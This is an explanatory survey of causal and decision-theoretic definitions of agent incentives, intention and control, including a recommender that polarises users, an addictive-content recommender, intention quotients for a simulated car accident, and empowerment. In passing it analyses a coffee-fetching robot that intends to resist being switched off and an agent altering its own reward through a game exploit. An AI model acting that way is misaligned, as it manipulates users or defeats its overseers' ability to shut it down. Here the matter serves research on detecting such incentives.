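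Even with a perfect model, the program may change opinions as a side effect. Suppose the moderate user would click on 9 political posts instead of 6. Political posts would then have the higher predicted reward, 9 compared with 8, and the user would end up with extreme opinions even though the program had no incentive to change them. Carey introduces the *impact incentive* for cases like this. Roughly, an impact incentive exists if every optimal policy makes a variable differ from what it would have been under some baseline policy, whether or not the difference helps the agent.

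One remedy is to penalize moving the variable away from its baseline. If the company deducts 2 from the reward whenever the user's opinions change, political posts earn 7, and the program goes back to apolitical ones. But the penalty creates a new instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because apolitical posts earn 8 and would earn only 6 if the opinions responded as though the program had shown political posts. Such an incentive can be desirable, as it is here, where the program gains by leaving the user's opinions alone. Carey thinks a penalty suits a company that wants to prevent opinions from drifting for any reason, including the influence of people who post extremist content. Removing the incentive is better if the company only wants to avoid manipulation and does not mind users finding new interests.

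The strength of the original incentive would be hard to measure, because we would need to know how a user would respond to political posts while holding the opinions they would have had after reading apolitical ones. No experiment can put one person in both situations at once, so we would have to make further assumptions to estimate the answer from data.

### Earlier versions of the incentive

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) gave the first version of the definition in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. An agent has an *intervention incentive* on a variable if it could gain utility by choosing that variable's equation as well as its decision. Their example is a program that recommends how many calories someone should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. The program would do better if it could make the user more active. It would also do better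 if it could upgrade the tracker's software, because more accurate step counts would improve its recommendations.

The graphical test for an intervention incentive requires a directed path from the variable to a utility, after we remove the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot improve it. Because the test does not require a path from the decision to the variable, there can be an intervention incentive on something the agent cannot affect, such as the opinions a user held before seeing any posts. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues recognised this, and compared it to wishing that gravity were weaker. They thought such incentives could still matter because a model may leave out some of an agent's options. They cited a demonstration that the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, which an agent might in principle use to alter its own reward.

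Carey and colleagues objected that, on this definition, a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot bring this about. Their *control incentive* fixed this with a nested counterfactual, which counts only changes that the agent's decision could make. In their example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer would gain from controlling both attendance and student illness, but the decision affects only attendance, so only attendance has a control incentive. The control incentive is similar to the control constraint on intention, except that it concerns the control an agent has rather than the control it believes it has.

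The 2021 revision changed less. It renamed the incentive to emphasise that controlling the variable is a means to utility. It also requires the inequality to hold after the same observation for every optimal policy, whereas the 2020 version allowed the observation to differ between policies. The graphical test stayed the same.

### Incentives and actual agents

Whether there is an incentive can depend on which part of a system we treat as the agent. Carey discusses a program that uses *Q-learning*, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, and its action affects the reward by changing the state of the world, the graph permits an incentive on that state. If we instead treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the incentive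 disappears, because that part's utility is the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action but not on what happens next. The program's behaviour, and any harm it does by changing the world, are the same under both descriptions.

Even when we agree on the model, an incentive is a fact about optimal policies, and an actual agent may not have noticed it. A recommender that has seen few users may not have learned that political posts change their opinions. Similarly, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on adding incentives to software agents, points out that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour if it does not enter the agent's decision problem. Conversely, if Bob has not noticed that his insurance has lapsed, he acts to get the payment even though he has no incentive to get it in the objective model.

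An agent can also have some other reason for doing what the incentive favours. Suppose the company trained its recommender to imitate a human editor who likes politics. The recommender might show the same political posts as one that maximised clicks, and the user's opinions would become just as extreme. The incentive on those opinions would be the same, because the task of maximising clicks has not changed. But the recommender would show political posts because the editor did, and it might keep showing them even if they had no effect on anyone's opinions.

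## Which particular outcomes does an agent intend?

A recommender may show political posts to get clicks, or only because it learned to copy an editor. We cannot tell which from the incentives, because they depend on the task and not on the recommender's reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intending to affect a variable concerns the agent's reasons, but it identifies only the variable. By this test, a surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives. A second definition, based on the best value the variable could take, is needed to show that the surgeon aims for the patient to survive. Ward and colleagues replace this second definition with an account in which an agent intends particular outcomes in particular settings, so it can intend a result in one setting but not in another.

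### One outcome, then several

The account develops in three steps. In the first, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also sure to produce the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends them to grow.

The second step covers agents with several reasons for acting. Alice also gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Giving also puts her on the mailing list for a newsletter, which she does not care about. Suppose the three benefits are worth 5, 4 and 3 to her and the donation costs her 6, so giving is worth 6 overall and keeping the money is worth 0. If she were assured of one benefit whether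 or not she gave, she would still give, because keeping the money would be worth 5 at most. If she were assured of any two, she would keep the money, because that would be worth at least 7. Each benefit therefore belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that would stop her giving if they were assured, so Alice intends each of them. She does not intend the newsletter, which belongs to no minimal set because adding it to a pair makes no difference.

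The definition does not imply that Alice intends all three benefits *together*, since assuring any two would remove her motive. Other numbers would not change this if the values simply add up. She would still have a motive after two benefits were assured only if the third were worth more than the donation costs, and in that case she would give for the third alone. The same problem arose with Louis's riskier bomb.

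Sets of outcomes also help to identify means. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that has to fetch coffee must get beans, run the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off. They draw these steps as a chain in which each leads to the next, so assuring any one of them also assures the coffee. The robot intends each step in this chain, and the same is true if the steps are independent. Suppose the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility and each step it performs subtracts 1, so that fetching the coffee has a utility of 7. If the robot did nothing, assuring one or two of the steps would not produce coffee, but assuring all three would, with nothing subtracted from the utility of 10. The three steps therefore form a minimal set, and the robot intends each of them, including staying switched on.

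### The spy and the minefields

The third step takes the setting into account. A spy in the enemy's navy can send signals that direct submarines east or west, and wants them to enter a minefield. He intends them to go east when the minefield is to the east, and west when it is to the west. Sometimes a signal does not arrive and the submarines pick a direction at random. If they then enter the minefield, Ward and colleagues deny that the spy intentionally caused this, because it would have happened whatever he did.

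Suppose the signal arrives with probability 0.8, a random choice is equally likely to go either way, and the spy gets a utility of 1 if the submarines enter the minefield. We can compare signalling with staying silent, in which case the submarines always choose at random:

| Does the signal arrive if sent? | Direction of a random choice | Probability | Result of signalling | Result of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
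| Yes | Towards the mines | 0.4 | Enter | Enter |
| Yes | Away from them | 0.4 | Enter | Avoid |
| No | Towards the mines | 0.1 | Enter | Enter |
| No | Away from them | 0.1 | Avoid | Avoid |

Signalling is worth 0.9 and silence is worth 0.5. If in the second row the submarines were going to enter the minefield anyway, silence would also be worth 0.9. Guaranteeing that they enter in any other row where signalling leads them there would add nothing. So, when the alternative is silence, the spy intends them to enter the minefield only in the second row.

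The third row gives the result Ward and colleagues want, but the result in the first row is harder to accept. There the signal arrives, the submarines obey it, and they enter the minefield as the spy hoped. It is odd that whether he intended this should depend on which way they would have gone by chance, which he does not know. Comparing his signal with a misleading one that steers the submarines away gives a better result. The misleading signal has a value of only 0.1, and raising this to 0.9 requires guaranteeing that the submarines enter the minefield in both of the first two rows, so he intends that outcome in both.

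### Fixing an outcome in some settings only

An ordinary intervention fixes a variable's value in every setting. To guarantee an outcome only in chosen settings, Ward and colleagues introduce the *contextual intervention*, which replaces a variable's equation in those settings and keeps the original elsewhere. In a causal influence model, each variable normally has its own background factor, but a contextual intervention can depend on all the background factors, since together they determine the setting.

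In the full definition, an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of some variables *O* in a setting *e* if it meets three conditions:

- There is a set of variables *Y* that contains everything in *O*, and a set of chosen settings for each variable in *Y*. For the variables in *O*, these settings include *e*.
- For some alternative policy π′ in the reference set, E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with each variable in *Y* as under π in its chosen settings].
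- The inequality fails if we drop anything from *Y* or from any of the sets of chosen settings.

The first condition allows for agents with several reasons, like Alice. The second is the familiar test of whether the agent still has a reason to prefer its own policy once the outcomes are guaranteed. The third excludes side effects, as the 2018 definition does, and also settings where the policy makes no difference. The probabilities and equations come from the agent's subjective model. The definition sets no minimum probability for an intended outcome, so an assassin who thinks a shot is very unlikely to hit can still intend to kill.

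### A recommender that maximises viewing

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a recommender that gets a reward of 1 if a user watches what it shows and 0 otherwise. Users are equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender has data on their past behaviour that shows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch anything addictive, but otherwise watch only what matches their preference.

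There are two settings, one for each preference. Suppose the recommender always shows addictive content, which has an expected utility of 1. The table gives the expected utility of four other policies, first as they stand and then with viewing assured in one or both settings:

| Viewing assured | Always drama | Always comedy | Always the wrong genre | Always the preferred genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
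| In neither setting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| In the comedy setting | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| In the drama setting | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| In both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first alternative to the addictive policy is always showing drama, which half of users would watch. If users were also guaranteed to watch in the comedy setting, the drama policy's expected utility would rise from 0.5 to 1, matching the addictive policy's. The recommender therefore intends users to watch in the comedy setting. Guaranteeing viewing in the drama setting as well would add nothing, so the minimality condition excludes that setting.

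If we compare the addictive policy with always showing comedy, the recommender intends viewing in the drama setting instead. If the reference set contains both alternatives, the recommender intends viewing in each setting, but we need a different comparison to establish each intention. If the alternative is always showing the wrong genre, one comparison is enough to establish both intentions, because that policy earns nothing unless we guarantee some viewing and matches the addictive policy only when we guarantee viewing in both settings.

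### When another policy is just as good

Always showing the preferred genre, which Ward and colleagues call the "helpful" policy, is as good for the recommender as always showing addictive content. If the helpful policy is in the reference set, does the recommender still intend users to watch?

The definition is ambiguous on this point. The second condition requires the inequality to hold for *some* alternative policy. The third requires it to fail for any smaller set, but it is unclear whether it must fail for that same alternative or for every policy in the reference set. If it must fail for every policy, the helpful policy removes every intention, because it satisfies the inequality with nothing assured and so no larger set can be minimal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has this consequence because both of its conditions use the best alternative in the reference set.

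The more lenient reading compares the agent's policy with one alternative at a time, and it also gives sensible results for Daniel's choice of programme. On this reading, the recommender still intends viewing relative to always showing drama, whether or not the set also includes the helpful policy. Ward and colleagues probably mean this reading. Their proofs use a single alternative throughout, and they restate the 2018 definition relative to one alternative policy. They also conclude that the addictive recommender intentionally causes users to watch, just after pointing out that the helpful policy is equally good.

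Compared with the helpful policy, the recommender does not intend viewing, which seems right. It shows addictive content rather than nothing to get people to watch, but that can't be why it shows addictive content rather than what users prefer, since both get the same viewing. A company worried about manipulation would want to know the reason for this second choice, and the model doesn't include one.

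The lenient reading still depends on a sensible choice of alternatives. Suppose Bob, who burned his garage for the insurance, could have burned down his house too. The house is uninsured and worth 100 to him. Burning the garage alone is worth 20, and burning both is worth −80. If the house were going to survive either way, burning both would also be worth 20. So if the reference set includes burning both, the lenient reading implies that Bob burned his garage intending to keep his house standing. This is true in a strained sense, but an investigator would not list it among his reasons.

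### Rare settings

The minimality condition on settings can also remove too much when the action has a cost. Bob's insurer honours claims with probability 0.8. Suppose this depends on which assessor handles the claim. The first gets the case with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1, and both would pay. A third would refuse. Burning the garage is still worth 0.8 × 50 − 20 = 20.

If Bob left the garage alone but were guaranteed a payment whenever the first assessor had the case, he would expect 0.7 × 50 = 35. This is more than 20, so the guarantee would remove his motive. A guarantee covering only the second assessor would give him 5, which is not enough. The set that includes both assessors is not minimal, because the first is enough alone. The definition therefore implies that Bob did not intentionally cause the payment if the second assessor handles the claim and pays.

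This is clearly wrong, since Bob does not care who signs the cheque. The error arises because avoiding the loss of the garage compensates him for missing some of the payments. It might be better to remove only the settings where assuring the outcome adds nothing to the value of the alternative. This would keep both assessors in and, in the recommender example, still exclude the drama setting when the alternative is always to show drama.

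### Intended outcomes and actual causes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in its subjective model. Actual causation concerns particular events, such as one person's smoking causing their cancer, rather than general truths such as "smoking causes cancer".

An event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it. Halpern (2015) illustrates this in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw clearly caused the bottle to shatter, yet it fails the intuitive but-for test, which counts one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first.

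Halpern solves this by allowing other variables to be held fixed at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold this fixed and suppose that Suzy did not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was an actual cause. One event is an actual cause of another if both happened, the second would not have happened if the first had been changed in some way while some set of other variables kept their actual values, and no part of the first event meets these conditions by itself.

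The proof that an agent's decision is an actual cause of the outcomes it intends relies on the minimality condition. Suppose the recommender intends users to watch in the setting where they prefer comedy, and the alternative policy is always to show drama. If these users would also have watched the drama, guaranteeing that they watch would have made no difference, and the minimality condition would have removed that setting. So the alternative policy must lead to a different result there, which means the recommender's decision passes the but-for test as a cause of viewing.

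This reasoning is enough when we assure only one outcome. When we assure several, one may affect another, and the but-for test may fail. The theorem still holds, because the other assured outcomes keep their actual values, and Halpern's definition lets us hold them fixed at those values.

Ward and colleagues also infer that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy. The reasoning works if the agent intends only that outcome, since assuring something that would happen anyway achieves nothing. But it can fail when there are several. Suppose Nadia has agreed to feed a friend's cat and wants to use up a tin of food that is about to expire. If she does not go, a neighbour will notice and give the cat a meal from another tin. One meal keeps the cat well, but two would make it sick. Using up the tin is worth 2 to Nadia, the cat's health is worth 2,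 and going costs her 1. Her alternative is to stay at home:

| Assured if Nadia stays at home | What happens to the cat | Value to Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The neighbour feeds it, and it is well | 2 |
| The cat is well | The same | 2 |
| The cat eats the old tin | The neighbour feeds it too, and it is sick | 2 |
| Both | It eats the old tin and is well | 4 |

Going is worth 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 to Nadia, so she would lose her reason to go only if both outcomes were guaranteed. By the definition, she intentionally causes the cat to be well, even though it would have been well whatever she did.

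This example is consistent with the theorem. If we freeze the fact that the cat ate the old tin and suppose that Nadia stayed at home, the cat gets two meals and is sick, so her visit is an actual cause of its being well. Ward and colleagues then argue, mistakenly, that if no decision would change an outcome, no decision can be an actual cause of it. That would be true if every cause had to pass the but-for test, but Halpern introduced freezing because some causes fail it.

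An agent can also cause an outcome it wants without intending it. In the spy example, the signal may arrive when the submarines would have gone towards the mines by chance without it. The signal is then like Suzy's rock, and the random choice is like Billy's. If the model has a variable for whether the submarines choose at random, we can freeze the fact that they did not. With that fact frozen, they would have stayed where they were without the signal, so the signal is an actual cause of their entering the minefield. But compared with silence, the spy does not intend that outcome in this setting.

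### Reading possible intentions off a graph

Intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, and Ward and colleagues prove it in much the same way. If the graph has no directed path from the decision through a variable to a utility, guaranteeing that variable's outcome adds nothing to the value of the alternative policy, so the minimality condition excludes the variable. If there is such a path, we can let each variable on it copy the one before. The agent's utility then depends entirely on the variable's outcome, so the agent intends that outcome.

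Ward and colleagues take the shared graphical test as evidence that intentions correspond to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Intentions and incentives are still not equivalent. The owner who bombs the plane has an incentive to control the passengers' deaths but does not intend them.

### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues show that their definition refines the first part of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition. If an agent intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense, it intentionally causes the variable's outcome in at least one setting. We can show this by assuring the variable in every setting, as the 2018 test does, and then removing settings until no more can be removed without breaking the inequality. At least one setting must remain, because otherwise the variable would not have been needed.

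They disagree more sharply with the second part, about intending to *bring about* a value. Suppose that 20 per cent of the recommender's users fall asleep with the app running, which the recommender cannot affect, and that the app then plays for 8 hours. Of the rest, half prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and each watches for 1 hour if the content is addictive or suits them. The recommender's reward is the number of hours the app plays. Always showing addictive content gives an average reward per user of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, and always showing drama gives 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.

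On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends to affect the number of hours and to bring about the best number its policy could lead to, which is 8. It therefore intends 8 hours of play to a sleeping user, which it cannot influence, but does not intend the one hour that results from its choice of content.

Contextual interventions reverse these verdicts. Guaranteeing an hour of viewing in the comedy setting raises the value of the drama policy from 2 to 2.4, which is enough to match the addictive policy. Guaranteeing 8 hours in the sleeping setting adds nothing. The recommender therefore intends the hour of comedy lovers' viewing but not the 8 hours of sleep.

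Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that the recommender only *hopes* its users will fall asleep, as someone with a lottery ticket hopes to win. A modeller could also represent sleep with a separate variable, which the recommender would not intend to affect. But if viewing then meant only that the app is playing, the 2018 definition would still not distinguish viewing that the recommender secures from viewing that would have happened anyway.

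The 2018 definition handles failed attempts more directly than the newer one. A doctor whose patient dies in surgery still intended to save the patient, because the 2018 definition takes into account everything the doctor thought possible. The newer definition covers what an agent intentionally *causes* in a given setting, and the doctor did not cause survival in the setting where the patient dies. Ward and colleagues hold that intent on their account does not depend on success, because it depends on the agent's subjective model. To apply their account to the doctor, we have to look at the settings where the operation would have worked and say that the doctor intended survival in those. This is reasonable, but the setting that actually occurred may not reveal what the agent was trying to do.

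### What the definition takes for granted

The definition covers models with a single decision. It can still apply to a long series of actions if the agent chooses a whole policy at the start. Ward and colleagues consider this a way of representing commitment to future actions, but the commitment is weak by Bratman's standards because nothing in the model explains why the agent should stick to the policy later. A model with several separate decisions would need a further account of how the intention behind one decision relates to the others.

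Each variable can also have only finitely many values. If a background factor could take any value on a continuous scale, each exact setting would usually have a probability of zero. We could then remove any one setting from a set without changing the expected utility, so no set would be minimal and the agent would intend nothing. To apply the definition to a continuous quantity, such as a car's position, we first have to divide it into ranges. As the example of Bob's assessors shows, how we divide the settings can affect what the agent counts as intending.

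The hardest requirement to meet is a utility function, together with the agent's own model of the world. The agent need not be optimal, at least on the lenient reading, because it only has to do better than the alternative in question. But calculating either side of the inequality requires knowing how much the agent values each outcome, which engineers usually cannot look up in a trained system.

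Compagno and Zennaro try to do without utilities. They use two copies of a causal model, one for what would happen if the agent did nothing and one for what happens when it acts. The agent's action in the second copy is some function of an outcome in the first. For example, someone turns on a heater if the room would otherwise be cold. The function need not be optimal or even sensible, so the method can represent agents that are biased or have limited computing power.

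Compagno and Zennaro also criticise models that add decision and utility variables, including the one Ward and colleagues use. They argue that linking an action to its intended effects creates a cycle in the causal graph. Ward and colleagues avoid this by comparing policies instead of drawing an arrow from the outcome back to the decision. Compagno and Zennaro also argue that such models treat the agent as one more mechanism, and so blur the difference between how a system behaves by itself and how it behaves when someone intervenes. A reference policy of doing nothing would restore much of that difference, if the agent has that option.

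The tradeoff is that their own method, in its basic form, covers only an agent that acts on one variable for the sake of one other. They leave multiple goals to future work. The basic method could represent someone who gives to charity only for the tax deduction, but not yet Alice, who needs more than one reason to give.

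## How can an agent's control over an outcome be measured?

Engineers can sometimes calculate how likely an outcome is given a trained system's behaviour, and how likely it would have been if the system had behaved differently, even without knowing what the system values. Cano Córdoba and colleagues base their method on comparing these probabilities. They designed it for investigating accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

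### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

An agent that knew everything about its environment and wanted only to hit the pedestrian would follow the policy that made a collision most likely. *Towards Responsible AI* gives three reasons why real agents fall short of this ideal even when they are aiming at something: training may have ended too early, the agent may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in an environment that differs slightly from the analyst's model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore measure how close the agent comes to the ideal.

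They represent the situation as a Markov decision process and use *probabilistic model checking*, a technique that calculates the exact probability that a policy will lead to a given event. For each state, they find the highest and lowest probabilities of the event under any allowed policy, and its probability under the agent's own policy. They then define two measures:

- The *scope of agency* is the highest probability minus the lowest.
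- The *intention quotient* is the agent's own probability minus the lowest, divided by the scope of agency.

The quotient is 1 if the agent's policy makes the event as likely as possible and 0 if it makes the event as unlikely as possible. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian on a dry road, where braking works well, and then on ice, where it hardly works at all:

| Road | Highest chance of a collision | Lowest | Under the car's policy | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
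|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875 |
| Icy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.05 | 0.045 ÷ 0.05 = 0.9 |

The quotients are almost the same, but on ice even the most careful driving leaves a 90 per cent chance of a collision. The quotient on ice is also sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. If the car's policy really gave a 0.91 probability of a collision instead of 0.945, the quotient would be only 0.2.

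For a sequence of states, the scope of agency is the average of the scopes at each state. The intention quotient is the average of the quotients at each state, weighted by scope. For a sequence of just the dry road and the ice, the scope would be 0.425 and the quotient would be (0.8 × 0.875 + 0.05 × 0.9) ÷ 0.85, or about 0.88. If the car had driven as carefully as possible once on the ice, the quotient would still be 0.82. This seems right, since careful driving could achieve very little by then.

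The unweighted average for scope works less well because it depends on how many states the analyst uses to model the same events. Suppose a car has complete control in one state, accelerates, and then skids through nine more states with no control. Its average scope is only 0.1. If the analyst had modelled the skid as a single state, the average would have been 0.5, although the car made the same decision with the same control.

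The analyst sets thresholds for reaching a verdict. When the scope is at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues find evidence of intentional behaviour if the quotient is at least 0.75, and evidence of non-intentional behaviour if it is at most 0.25. In all other cases, they say there is not enough evidence.

*Towards Responsible AI* calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests adjusting them to the standard of proof, which is higher in criminal cases than in civil ones. However, raising the threshold requires behaviour closer to the most harmful policy, which differs from requiring greater certainty about the agent's aims. A quotient of 0.75, for example, does not mean that the agent is 75 per cent likely to have intended the event.

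### Changing the circumstances

When the evidence is insufficient, Cano Córdoba and colleagues analyse similar sequences of events and average the results. An expert can propose these sequences by asking, for example, what would have happened if the car had been going more slowly. Software can also generate them by varying chosen features of the original sequence within set limits. In the 2023 version, these features can include the car's speed. *Towards Responsible AI* keeps the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same and varies only background conditions, such as how slippery the road was. A mathematical measure of distance between states can also identify similar sequences, but such distances take a lot of computation and can be hard to explain.

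Each alternative sequence must be possible in the model and must still end in the event, but it doesn't have to be one the agent would have produced. The analyst only needs to know, at each state in the sequence, how likely the event would be if the agent followed its policy from there.

The procedure adds sequences in batches and stops when it gives a conclusive result or reaches a preset limit. This could bias the result, because when a policy's true quotient is just short of a threshold, the estimate has several chances to cross it by luck. Analysts could avoid this by deciding beforehand how many sequences to examine.

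### The car and the pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their method on a simulated accident. A car drives along a slippery road towards a crossing, where a parked truck blocks its view of a pedestrian. The pedestrian starts to cross and the car hits them. The model has about 120,000 states, and in each one the car can brake, accelerate or coast. The researchers excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, so that the comparison would not include cars that avoid accidents by hardly moving.

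On the original sequence, the car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, so there was not enough evidence. The researchers then added alternative sequences in batches of five. These varied how slippery the road was and where, how careful the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was in the way. The results, averaged over five runs once they had added alternatives, were:

| Sequences analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
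|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 sequences, both measures reached their thresholds, and the method found evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. The analysis took just over five minutes.

The researchers also compared this policy with two others. *Towards Responsible AI* reports the same results and explains how each policy was meant to behave:

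| Design of the policy | Sequences analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street, hitting the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The three policies were hard to tell apart on the original sequence, where none of them had much control, but they differed clearly on a sequence where the car had more control. The comparison therefore supports the idea of changing the circumstances, but it is weaker evidence that the quotient measures intention, because the researchers wrote the policies themselves and tested them in a single situation. *Towards Responsible AI* acknowledges that a more thorough test would compare the results with people's judgements of what the cars intended.

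It also proposes that a middling quotient can indicate negligence or recklessness, as it did for the car that ignored the pedestrian. But if the pedestrian steps out directly in front, a car that ignores them and one that is trying to hit them may both keep going, and both would then have a quotient of 1. The quotients differ only when a car trying to hit the pedestrian would have to respond to what they do, for example by waiting until they are in the road.

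Investigating a real accident would be harder, because the analyst would need an accurate model of the environment and would have to express the car's program as a policy within it. If the program were a neural network, the analyst would have to test it in enough situations to learn what it does in all the relevant states. Estimating probabilities from a sample of simulated drives would take less computation than calculating them exactly, but would be less precise.

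### Why a high quotient does not identify an aim

Bob burned his garage for the insurance and destroyed Alice's car in the process. Since he could only burn the garage or leave it alone, the measures are easy to calculate at the moment of his decision:

| Event | Highest probability | Lowest | Under Bob's policy | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
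| Alice's car burns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The policy that is best for getting the payment is also best for destroying the car, so both events have the highest possible quotient. The scope is greater for the event Bob did not intend. The measures show what his behaviour promoted but not what he wanted. Ward and colleagues' definition distinguishes the two events by comparing how he would value his options if either were already guaranteed.

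Changing the circumstances can help. Suppose the analyst adds a case where Bob knows his insurance has lapsed, so he leaves the garage alone. His quotient for destroying the car is 0 in that case and 1 in the original, an average of 0.5. The new case does not affect his quotient for the payment, since no sequence without insurance can end in a payment. But to think of varying the insurance, the analyst needs some idea of what Bob wanted. The result also depends on the mix of cases. If three out of four have no insurance, the average for the car falls to 0.25, which counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

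The method can also fail to detect an aim. Suppose the assassin who shoots from far away has a 0.001 chance of killing his victim. Going closer would raise the chance to 0.9, but he would be caught. Staying at home would reduce it to 0. His scope is 0.9 and his quotient is about 0.001, so by this method his choice is evidence that he was *not* trying to kill. *Towards Responsible AI* proves that an agent's quotient for avoiding an event is always 1 minus its quotient for reaching it, so the assassin's quotient for sparing his victim is about 0.999. If we exclude the close shot as unrealistic, his quotient for killing rises to 1, but his scope falls to 0.001, which is far too low to draw a conclusion.

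The assassin has a low quotient because he is balancing murder against staying out of prison. *Towards Responsible AI* recognises that agents with several goals may not follow the best policy for any one of them, but leaves the analysis of conflicting intentions for future work. Without a measure of what the agent was willing to give up, the quotient seems unable to distinguish the assassin from someone who does not want to kill.

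*Towards Responsible AI* also uses the quotient to define commitment. An agent is committed to an event if, from some point in the sequence onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the event is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. This definition is too easy to meet when the sequence ends in the event, because the chosen point can be the final state, where the event has already happened and the threshold no longer applies. The definition needs to require that commitment begin while the outcome is still open.

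### Control that the agent does not know about

The calculations use the analyst's model of the world, which may differ from what the agent believes. If Bob's insurance has lapsed without his noticing, no policy he follows can produce a payment, so his scope of agency for the payment is 0. His scope and quotient for destroying Alice's car are still 1. The results are therefore evidence that he meant to destroy the car but not that he wanted the money, when the reverse is true.

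A similar problem can affect the comparison with other policies. A policy in a Markov decision process can respond to everything in the state, including things the driver could not have seen. Unless the analyst restricts the allowed policies, the safest one may slow down for a pedestrian hidden behind the truck. The scope of agency then measures the control that a driver who knew about the pedestrian would have had.

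Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to find evidence of intention, partly because they lack access to the agent's beliefs. *Towards Responsible AI* adds that this evidence can be useful even when the agent is mistaken. A car that regularly speeds because it misreads the signs is as dangerous to other road users as one that speeds on purpose. This is a good reason to hold its manufacturer responsible, but it does not show that the car intended to speed.

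### Empowerment

The scope of agency measures control over one event that the analyst has chosen. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure of an agent's control over everything it can perceive. They took the idea from information theory, which measures how much a signal at one end of a channel reveals about the signal at the other. For empowerment, the agent's actions are the signal that goes in, and what its sensors later register is the signal that comes out:

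Empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is the state of the agent's sensors at the end of it. The *mutual information* *I*(*A*; *S*) is the uncertainty about *S* minus the uncertainty that remains once we know *A*. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the possible action sequences.

Suppose a robot in the middle of a room can move one square north, south, east or west, and its sensors register which square it is on. If it chooses each direction with probability 1/4, it is equally likely to end up on any of four squares, so the uncertainty about its position is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing its action removes all the uncertainty, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves would leave it where it is, so it could end up on only three different squares and its empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the floor carried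 the robot in a random direction whatever it did, its position would still vary, but its empowerment would be 0.

If the robot always goes north, its actual choices carry no information, but its empowerment in the middle of the room is still 2 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. An introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment* (2013), notes that even an agent driven by empowerment does not act according to the probabilities that achieve the maximum. Empowerment is therefore comparable to the scope of agency, but has no counterpart to the intention quotient.

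Klyubin and colleagues count only control that the agent can perceive. In their example, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this does not add to your empowerment if you never perceive any result. Any effect of its actions that the agent can perceive counts, whether or not it is useful. They imagine an animal living in total darkness, where its eyes waste energy. If evolution favoured empowerment, it would tend to remove the eyes. But if the animal could produce a flash it could see, evolution would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no other use.

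The formula has no term for objectives, so it ignores them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how much this can matter with an example in which a robot assists a person for three steps. The person has one of four possible goals. The robot can either make seven switches respond to the person, though none affects any goal, or let the person reach whichever goal they want.

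With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each of the three steps. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. When the robot helps with the goals, the person can reach any of the four at any step, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore give them the switches, which are useless to them, instead of helping with the goals.

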